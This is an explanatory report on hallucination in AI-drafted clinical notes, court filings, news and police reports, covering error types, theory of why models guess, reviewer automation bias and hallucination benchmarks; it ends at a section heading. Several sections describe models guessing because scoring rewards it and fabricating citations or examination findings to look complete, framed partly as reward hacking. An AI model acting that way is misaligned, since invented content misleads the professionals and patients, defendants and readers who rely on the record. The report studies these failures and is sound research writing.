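# Hallucination in AI-drafted records and how far people rely on it: medicine, law, journalism and policing

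## What hallucination means when a model drafts a factual record

A hallucination is content that a language model presents as fact without support from its source material or the real world. Examples include invented court cases and made-up quotations. Doctors, lawyers, journalists and police officers now use language models to draft clinical notes, court filings, news copy and incident reports. They then check the drafts and take responsibility for them. Errors can be hard to spot because they appear among correct sentences and are written just as well.

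A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to estimate how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. After "the patient denies chest", for example, it rates "pain" as far more likely than "furniture". To produce a document, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the estimate on the longer text until it reaches a stopping point. NIST, the US standards agency, explained in a 2024 document on the risks of generative AI that this kind of prediction can produce accurate text but can also produce text that is false or contradicts itself.

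### From recording to signature

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the steps. A microphone picks up the voices, and the device converts the signal into numbers. Speech-recognition software turns these into a transcript, choosing likely words where the audio is ambiguous, and may label each stretch of speech with a speaker. A language model then drafts the note from the transcript and instructions about the format.

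Each stage works only from the output of the stage before it. If the software attributes the doctor's question about chest pain to the patient, the language model starts from a complaint the patient never made. A grimace, or a lump that the doctor feels but does not mention aloud, never enters the transcript.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* holds the user accountable for the accuracy of the record and requires every note to be checked before it is added. It also lets an organisation delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool. The source record, meaning the audio, transcript, file or document against which someone can check a draft, may therefore be deleted soon after sign-off.

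Police software works in much the same way. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, describes tools that turn audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer fills in some blanks and submits the edited version. Lawyers and reporters more often start from documents. They upload a file, or they use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool fetches documents for the question and the model answers from them, usually with citations. A tool can also draw on both recordings and documents. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* mentions health records as a possible extra input, so a sentence in a note may come from an old entry rather than the conversation.

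### One false sentence in ten

Suppose a doctor speaks to a patient by telephone, and an ambient scribe drafts this note:

1. The patient, a 52-year-old teacher, telephoned about a cough that began three weeks ago.
2. The cough is dry and worse at night.
3. She reports no fever, breathlessness or blood.
4. She has never smoked.
5. She has taken ramipril for high blood pressure since March.
6. She has no known drug allergies.
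7. On examination the chest was clear, with no wheeze or crackles.
8. The doctor thought the cough a likely side effect of ramipril.
9. The doctor stopped ramipril and prescribed losartan.
10. She will call again in four weeks, or sooner if she becomes breathless or feverish.

The recording supports nine of these sentences. The seventh has no basis, because the patient was in her kitchen, the doctor was at a desk across town, and nobody listened to her chest with a stethoscope.

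Sentence 7 is a hallucination, specifically a faithfulness error, which is a statement that departs from the source (here, the telephone call). It is also a factual error, a statement that is false about the world whatever the source contains. The patient's lungs may well have been clear, but a reader will take the sentence to mean that someone listened to them, and no one did.

With small changes to the case, only one of the two labels would apply. If the patient said "March" but had really started the tablets in May, sentence 5 would be faithful to the call but factually wrong. If the draft added that ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, which nobody mentioned on the telephone, the addition would be true but unsupported. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a model's summary of a news article that correctly dated a London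 mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. They call additions from outside the source extrinsic hallucinations, and use "intrinsic" for summaries that garble material in the source. Sentence 7 is extrinsic. They also defend true additions because background knowledge can improve a summary. That seems reasonable for a news digest but works badly for a medical record, where even a true addition misleads the reader about what took place in the consultation.

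Now suppose the patient also mentioned that her father had died of lung cancer, but the draft doesn't include this. Leaving out something important from the source is called an omission. Omissions need a separate count because a reviewer who checks every sentence of the note against the recording won't find them. To find them, the reviewer has to go through the recording and check that each important point is in the note.

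The last label is misgrounded citation, a reference to a real source that does not support the statement attached to it. Suppose the software links each sentence to a moment in the transcript, and sentence 7 links to the doctor's question about wheezing. That moment exists, but it does not show that anyone examined the patient. Emsley (2023) describes the same fault in *ChatGPT*, an editorial in a schizophrenia journal. The chatbot had supplied a list of references on the thalamus, a brain region, and one was a well-known study that did not focus on the thalamus. Emsley could not trace three of the others, which look like inventions.

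Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on what one checks it against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, break a model's output into claims. An evaluator specifies a reference world, which may be a document, a database or the real world, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and it answers a question about his address by pointing out that he is fictional. That answer is wrong if the evaluator checks it against the passage, but right if the reference is the real world.

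The recording contains no examination, but under the scheme the claim in sentence 7 is false only if we assume that anything missing from the recording did not happen. Without that assumption, the claim's truth is unknown. The assumption is safe for a telephone call. At a doctor's surgery, however, the doctor may listen to a chest in silence, so the same unsupported sentence could be correct, and only someone who was in the room would know. The definition does not cover omissions, because *C*(*y*) holds only what the draft contains.

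*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. It classes a false statement that matches outdated training data as a failure of factuality. The distinction helps developers, who need different remedies for the two faults, but does little for a nurse or judge, who reads a false statement in the record either way. The wider sense therefore suits records better.

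Sentence 7 looks normal because notes about a cough usually include a sentence like it. An examination usually comes between the history and the diagnosis, a template may have a heading for it, and "no wheeze or crackles" is a stock phrase. The finding also fits the plan, since clear lungs make a drug side effect more likely. Kuhn lists the overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns among the faults of note generation, and warns that people may check a note less carefully if it reads as if a clinician wrote it. Auditors have found invented examinations in real notes too.

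The word "hallucination" has critics. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that in psychiatry it means a false perception, and that a language model perceives nothing. They prefer the less familiar "confabulation", the production of false details without awareness that they are false. NIST also uses that word, while Emsley argues for "fabrication" and "falsification", the vocabulary of research misconduct. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, would keep "hallucination" for speech recognisers that insert words nobody spoke and use "confabulation" for a language model's inventions. An ambient scribe could produce both. Researchers also define "confabulation" differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one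 run to the next, whereas *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that persist whatever the settings.

### What each record is for

How much a false sentence matters depends on who will read it and what they will do with it. The MDU, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, lists several uses for a clinical note in *Effective record keeping*: reminding the doctor what happened, informing the next colleague who sees the patient, and providing evidence if anyone questions the care. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, requires records to be clear, accurate, legible and made at the time or soon after, as set out in its *Annex* of extracts from its professional code. In American hospitals, a federal rule, *42 CFR 482.24* in the eCFR, requires the record to support the diagnosis and the person responsible for the care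 to authenticate each entry. Billing staff also work from the note.

Much of a clinical note reports what the patient said. "She reports no fever" is correct if she said so, even if she had one. But an examination finding is a claim about her body, so her words can't make it correct. If another doctor hears crackles in the teacher's chest a week later, sentence 7 will make them look new, and the doctor may treat her as if her illness began after the call.

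A court filing exists to persuade a judge, so one-sidedness is not an error. The lawyer who signs it vouches for it, and in American federal courts, under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The judge and clerks read the filing, opposing lawyers have to answer it, and an authority the judge accepts can end up in the decision and then in later cases. Errors include a precedent that does not exist, a quotation that does not appear in the judgment, a real judgment cited for a proposition it does not support, and a fact with no basis in the evidence.

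In news stories, a byline and an editor's decision to publish take the place of a legal signature. The public and other newsrooms rely on these stories but can rarely see the reporter's notes. An article that faithfully summarises a false press release is still wrong if it presents the contents as fact, because the outlet vouches for the events and not just for the document. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, counts as misinformation any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. This is close to the test an editor would apply.

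Ferguson points out that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges. Judges use it to decide whether the police had probable cause (sufficient grounds for an arrest or search) and whether to detain someone before trial, and both sides use it in plea bargaining. The officer submits the report as the official narrative, so a remark attributed to the wrong speaker or a movement that nobody made becomes part of the officer's account.

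Audio is an incomplete source for a police report, because an officer also has to report what he saw. A sentence about a bulge in a jacket may be true even if nothing in the audio supports it. The video may show whether it is, but if it doesn't, the report has to rely on the officer's memory.

### Reliance and the errors that remain

Reliance means acting on a model's output or adopting it as one's own. Overreliance is reliance on output that is wrong. The doctor who signs the telephone note unchanged relies on all ten sentences but overrelies only on sentence 7. Signing a flawless draft unread is risky, but it is not overreliance, because the draft contains no errors. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it.

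The detection rate is the share of errors in a draft that a reviewer notices and corrects. A residual error is one that remains after human review, in the version the professional signs, files or publishes. Suppose a clinic holds 100 telephone consultations, every draft note contains one invented examination, and the doctors delete 80 of these inventions. The detection rate is 80%, and 20 signed notes describe an examination that never happened. In general, if the drafts contain *E* errors and reviewers correct a share *d* of them, *E*(1 − *d*) remain, plus any they introduce while editing.

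A more accurate tool can still leave as many errors in the record if reviewers catch fewer of them. Suppose a second clinic's software invents only 25 examinations in 100 drafts, but its doctors have come to trust it and strike out only 5. That clinic also files 20 false notes. Counting errors in drafts gives *E* and testing reviewers gives *d*, but calculating the residual requires both. The residual is also hard to measure afterwards if the clinics have deleted their recordings. A colleague who opened the teacher's note would have only one clue left, the word "telephoned" in its first sentence.

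## Theory: why models write plausible errors and why reviewers miss them

The two imaginary clinics filed the same number of false notes, one because its software invented more examinations and the other because its doctors caught fewer of them. Researchers have theories about both problems, and the most developed theory of the software's errors is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

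### How true text can produce false statements

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. False statements in the training text can cause errors, but Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true.

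Their proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements of the kind found in the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. The examiner sets a cut-off at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A statement with a higher probability counts as "judged valid", and the rest count as "judged invalid". The theorem is then:

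error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

If a model misjudges 15% of the items, the error rate of its own statements will therefore be at least 30% minus the two corrections at the end.

The factor of 2 arises because errors fill only half of the test, so each one makes up 1/(2 × the number of errors) of the items. An error that passes the cut-off has at least twice that probability of appearing in the model's own text. Valid statements below the cut-off also matter, because a well-fitted model gives low-probability statements about as much total probability as real text does. If the valid ones account for little of that total, errors must account for the rest.

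The first correction is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second correction, δ, measures calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. δ is the gap between the share of real text and the share of the model's own text that lies above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because as long as it remains, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the predictions.

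A model can easily judge whether a word is spelled correctly, and so spell it correctly, because spelling follows rules that recur throughout the training text. But no rule connects a person's name with a birthday, so a model can learn the birthday only if the text contains it. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound: the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

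Facts that appear once matter because they can be used to estimate what a sample has missed, by a method Alan Turing devised. If many of the species in a naturalist's net turn up only once, the next catch is likely to include a new one. Likewise, a text in which many birthdays appear only once probably leaves out many others, and a calibrated model will fill these in with plausible dates. The bound is informative only for large bodies of text. By the paper's formula, the corrections take about 12 percentage points off the 20% with a million training examples, but only about one point with a billion. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

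The bound doesn't explain invented references, the errors that matter most in court filings. Publications are usually listed in many places, such as journal sites, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the *Nature* version and suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database does.

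### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when asked about an obscure birthday, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

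They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The test-setter picks a confidence threshold *t*, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. With no penalty, the same answer averages +0.6, so answering is better than abstaining.

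| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong. Both declined the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini first. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

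They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a question twice, and if it then judged its two answers inconsistent, the system replied "I don't know". This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced right answers, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. Even with the rule stated, all four models scored below zero without the remedy at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than declining every question.

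Developers can also put the penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier methods that reward right answers, give nothing for abstaining and deduct a fixed amount for errors. Each fixed penalty sets a single threshold for how confident the model should be before it answers, although a doctor may want more caution about a drug dose than about a patient's occupation. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead averages over all thresholds, which rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. Under one version, a wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence.

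### Can a model tell when to abstain?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, rather than from incentives. A transformer always has to produce a next token, they say, and its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than knowledge of the world. In their view, it therefore has no basis for deciding when to abstain, and rewards can't give it one. They propose an external checker that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks any claim that fails.

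The SimpleQA results count against the strong form of this argument. When told to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right. Without that instruction, it declined 63.2% of the questions and still got 16.0% right. About 43% of the answers it then gave were correct, roughly twice the rate when it was told to guess. It was more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong, so it must have had some usable signal of its own uncertainty. That signal is weak, however, and an external check is still worth having, because more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

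The dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable is partly about whether a model may refuse to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain. Both can be right. A program that answers only from a short list of facts and a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know", never hallucinates, but nobody could use it to draft a clinical note.

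### When the source is in front of the model

The bound on facts seen once concerns recall from training, so it has little bearing on an ambient scribe, which works from the transcript. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a statement counts as a fact only if it belongs to the distribution of documents the model learned from. By that standard, even a correct sentence about the teacher's cough would be a hallucination. The later theory allows for prompts, but it does not cover errors that depend on circumstances outside the prompt and the response, such as a chest examination done in silence. It also treats any response with a false statement as an error, so a note with one invented finding counts the same as a note with ten.

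The argument about guessing carries over better. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool still gains by guessing if the search finds nothing and the grader gives no credit for "I don't know". In a clinical note, the equivalent is an empty heading or the words "chest not examined". If developers judge drafts by how complete they look, they may train the model to fill in the heading. But the experiments used short questions with one right answer, so applying the argument to clinical notes is an extrapolation.

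A model can also fail to use information it has. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. In one illustration, the prompt offers Einstein and Fermi and says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because the theory and the name so often appear together. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% depending on the model and its settings. Models made many of these errors even though they gave the deciding fact correctly when asked about it separately.

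These questions were designed to make models fail, so the percentages don't indicate error rates in clinical notes. They do show that a familiar association can outweigh a fact in the prompt. In the telephone note, the familiar association was between a cough and a chest examination, and the fact that should have ruled one out was that the doctor and patient were in different places.

Errors can also enter before the language model receives the transcript. If a patient says she takes fifteen milligrams and the speech recogniser writes "fifty", a model that copies the transcript faithfully will record the wrong dose. Comparing the note with the transcript won't reveal the mistake, so someone would have to listen to the recording. Penalising the model for guessing wouldn't help either, because nothing in the transcript suggests any doubt.

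Models can also record inferences as observations. A patient might say that penicillin once upset her stomach, and the draft lists a penicillin allergy. A doctor might renew an inhaler without naming the condition, and the draft adds "asthma". The inference may be reasonable, but the note doesn't show that it is an inference. In a simulated consultation described in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), the patient had not mentioned any recent flare-ups, but the draft said that the patient was taking a drug to help with them.

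Template fields may also lead models to invent content, since a heading such as "Examination" calls for text even if nobody examined the patient. The closest experimental evidence concerns citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve openly available models 900 questions, with and without a request for sources. Requesting sources sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three that were only pretrained. The change in fabrication differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Requesting a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

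Naboulsi suspected that training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced, but the evidence is mixed. A scoring model that used only surface features of citations rated the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. However, fabrication was not concentrated where the theory had predicted, and Naboulsi concedes that the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite. Either explanation would lead to the same problem with a template, because a heading such as "Examination" is also an instruction, and a model that follows it too readily will write up an examination even if none took place.

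### Why a reviewer accepts the draft

A doctor who signs a false note may be capable of spotting the error. Automation bias first drew attention in aviation. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, recount that autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because crews became complacent and imperfect guidance impaired their decisions. They cite work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who in 1999 had students fly a simulated aircraft with or without an automated aid. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than those without it, and some followed its wrong instructions when reliable gauges contradicted them. Skitka attributed this to automated cues making people less likely to look for other evidence or think hard about the evidence they have.

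In a medical study that Schwartz and colleagues cite, clinicians similarly accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from about 82% to about 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

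Clinicians do not necessarily do worse with AI overall. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a large Swedish trial in which AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm from reliance as weaker, because it comes from single studies or limited designs. Deferring to a system that is usually right can improve average results while making its remaining errors harder to catch. A clinical draft may be harder to check than a mammogram, because the conversation it records has already ended.

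Attention also suffers when errors are rare, partly because people tire. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump, and they missed more jumps after the first half-hour. But rarity causes misses even in short sessions, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a find.

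The same effect occurs among radiologists at work. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms with known cancers into the normal caseload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases showed cancer. A doctor who has approved fifty accurate notes has a similar reason to skim the next one, though the size of the effect may differ because checking a note is a different task from searching an image.

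Fluent writing may make reviewers even less wary. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were somewhat more likely to judge the readable ones true. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that an authoritative style hides a language model's errors in much the same way, though they did not test this. Kalai and colleagues' theory helps explain why style is a poor guide to accuracy. A model learns grammar and tone well because they follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but whether a doctor examined a particular patient follows no such pattern. The model's prose therefore stays smooth even where the facts are uncertain, whereas a tired human author might leave a gap or a garbled phrase.

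The kind of error also matters. A doctor can spot an invented examination by reading the sentence and recognising that it didn't happen, but has to remember the father's lung cancer unprompted to notice that it is missing. Biro suggests that this difference between recognition and recall may make omissions the hardest errors to find, particularly if the doctor reviews notes after seeing several more patients, though the study did not test this explanation. Recognition can also fail, since a doctor who listens to twenty chests a day could easily "recognise" an examination that never took place.

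### When better software leaves as many errors

It is often easier to count flawed drafts than individual errors. If *h* is the share of drafts that contain an error and *c* is the detection rate, the share of signed records that still contain one is

residual = *h*(1 − *c*)

Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. Then 4% of drafts (10% × 40%) still contain an error after review. If better software halves the error rate to 5%, but reviewers grow less careful and catch only 20% of errors, the result is still 4% (5% × 80%). This calculation assumes that each flawed draft has one error and that reviewers add none of their own.

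These numbers are invented, and the fall in *c* is a hypothesis for experiments to test. The fall would also have to be large to cancel out the benefit of better software. If *h* halves, the residual stays the same only if the share of errors that reviewers miss doubles, which is impossible if they already miss more than half. In Wolfe's experiment, volunteers missed 7% of tools when tools were common and 30% when tools were fifty times rarer, so the share of pictures with a missed tool fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. If reviewers of AI drafts behave like those volunteers, errors in the final records will still fall as software improves, but by a smaller proportion than errors in the drafts.

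Detection could also fall even if every doctor reads as carefully as before. If developers fix the obvious errors first, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, and *c* will drop. To separate this effect from complacency, an experiment would have to plant the same errors in every condition and vary only how often they appear.

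## Benchmarks and automatic detectors: what they count

To estimate *h*, the share of drafts that contain an error, someone has to check many drafts. Doctors and lawyers are too expensive to do this often, so developers leave most of the counting to software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A detector looks for errors in a single text. Both compare the text with a reference, such as an answer key, an encyclopaedia, a source document or other answers from the same model, and the choice of reference determines which errors the software can find.

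### Short questions with the option to decline

The simplest benchmarks ask short factual questions and let the model decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including topics in health and law. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Each response counts as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted, which gives two measures:

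net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 30. Its net score is 60 − 10 = 50. Its hallucination rate is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%, because the rate includes only the 40 questions it didn't get right. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

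In the late-2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% right. Since its net score was 46, it must have got about 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. It came first because it declined to answer far more of the questions it would have missed. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was no higher than 46, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

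The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. That threshold is lenient for a drug dose. With a penalty of three points, the same answers would give Gemini 4 Carbon about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, although a model might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated the harsher penalty.

Scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a positive score and that the best had 13. The questions have since become slightly harder, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed those that had become too easy and those already public. Models scored two points lower on average on the new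 version.

These scores matter most to a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a precedent without giving it any documents, and much less to a doctor who uses an ambient scribe.

### Splitting a text into claims

A clinical note is longer than a quiz answer and is usually partly right. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, which deals with this by splitting a text into short claims and checking each one. They had models write biographies, broke the biographies into statements that each held one piece of information, and looked for support in Wikipedia. The score is the text's precision:

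precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the draft

ChatGPT, as it then was, scored 58%.

This method would split the first sentence of the telephone note into five claims: the patient is 52, she is a teacher, she telephoned, she has a cough, and it began three weeks ago. Sentence 7 would yield four unsupported claims: the doctor examined her chest, it was clear, there was no wheeze, and there were no crackles. If the other nine sentences yield 30 supported claims, the draft's precision is 30 ÷ 34, or 88%. Software that treated sentence 7 as a single claim would report 30 ÷ 31, or 97%, for the same draft. Precision figures are therefore comparable only if the same procedure was used to split the claims.

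High precision can also be misleadingly reassuring. A draft with 40 claims, 38 of them supported, has a precision of 95% and contains two false statements. Precision counts these equally, even if one is about the dose of a drug and the other is about the day of the week.

Precision takes no account of omissions. For those one needs recall, which starts from the source:

recall = important source facts that the draft includes ÷ all important source facts

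Suppose the consultation established 50 facts that belong in the note, and each of the 38 supported claims covers a different one. Recall is then 76%. If the software deletes both false claims and all but ten of the true ones, precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 20%. A developer who reports only precision could therefore improve the figure by leaving out most of what belongs in the note.

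Recall is harder to measure because someone has to decide which facts are important. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, avoid the decision by choosing a target number of facts, *K*, and dividing the number of supported claims by it, up to a maximum of 1. They then combine this figure with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

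With *K* = 50, the 40-claim draft has a recall of 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76 and an F1 of 0.84. This scoring works tolerably well for a general question, which many different sets of facts could answer. For a clinical note it rewards length, since any 38 true claims give the same score whether or not one of them mentions the father's lung cancer.

*VeriFact* (2025) checks claims in accounts of hospital stays against the patient's health record instead of Wikipedia. Its tests cover accounts written by people and by models, and compare checking whole sentences with checking smaller claims. Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a similar checker on statements from generated summaries of hospital stays. Its best configuration agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements, according to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

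That is a good result, but it does not mean that the checker finds 93.2% of errors. In a draft with 40 claims, it would mean about three disagreements, more than the two false statements in the example. Agreement can also be high because most claims are true. A program that approved all 40 claims would agree with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time and find neither error. To judge a checker, a hospital needs to know what share of false claims the checker flags and how many true claims it flags by mistake.

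### Checking a summary against its source

Grounding benchmarks give a model a document and test whether its answer keeps to that document, so they measure faithfulness rather than recall from training. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, published in December 2024, requires answers based only on documents of up to about 32,000 tokens. Other language models, acting as judges, first reject any response that fails to answer the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses. Without the first step, a reply that says almost nothing could pass because it contains no unsupported claims. FACTS uses judges from three developers because a model may rate text like its own more highly. The best model at launch passed 83.6% of tasks.

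Vectara, a company that sells search software, runs a leaderboard for summaries. Each model summarises the same set of documents, and a smaller program trained for the purpose estimates whether the source supports each summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the program flags as unsupported. Vectara's first results, in November 2023, were based on short documents and ranged from 3% for GPT-4 to 27% for a Google model. In November 2025 the company switched to longer and more varied documents, and several leading models had rates above 10%. The rates were higher because the task was harder, not because newer models were worse at summarising. A rate measured on short news articles is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will hallucinate when summarising an hour-long consultation or a bundle of court papers.

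Tests from 2026 come closer to professional work. One benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. Graders check each piece of work against the task's source documents and give it no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a court views a filing than an average over claims would be. Another benchmark, GDP.pdf, tests whether models can reason over long professional documents and meet detailed criteria. Artificial Analysis credits a response only if it meets all the criteria, and the best score it listed in October 2026 was 33%, by Meta's Muse Wonder Full. A response can also fail through an omission or faulty reasoning, so the other 67% is not a hallucination rate.

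### Ten answers to one question

Sometimes there is no answer key and no source document. Semantic entropy, the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, relies on the fact that a model which is guessing tends to guess differently each time. The software asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" count as one. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

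*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where Σ means adding up over the groups and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose someone asks ten times where a minor novelist was born. Seven answers mean Leeds, two mean Bradford and one means York. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers were Leeds and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each named a different town. The detector flags answers whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

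The detector misses errors that the model repeats consistently. If the novelist was in fact born in Hull, ten answers of "Leeds" still have an entropy of 0, and the detector passes them. Sentence 7 of the telephone note could easily be this kind of error, with the same invented examination in all ten drafts. The detector also flags some correct answers because they vary between runs. For example, a model asked to name a side effect of ramipril might say cough, dizziness or headache on different runs, all of which are correct.

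For a longer text, the method splits the draft into claims and turns each claim into questions. Checking 40 claims, with one question per claim and ten answers per question, would mean generating 400 answers, a lot of computing for one note. When a transcript exists, comparing the claims with it takes less computing and will also catch errors that the model repeats across its answers.

### Model judges and missing facts

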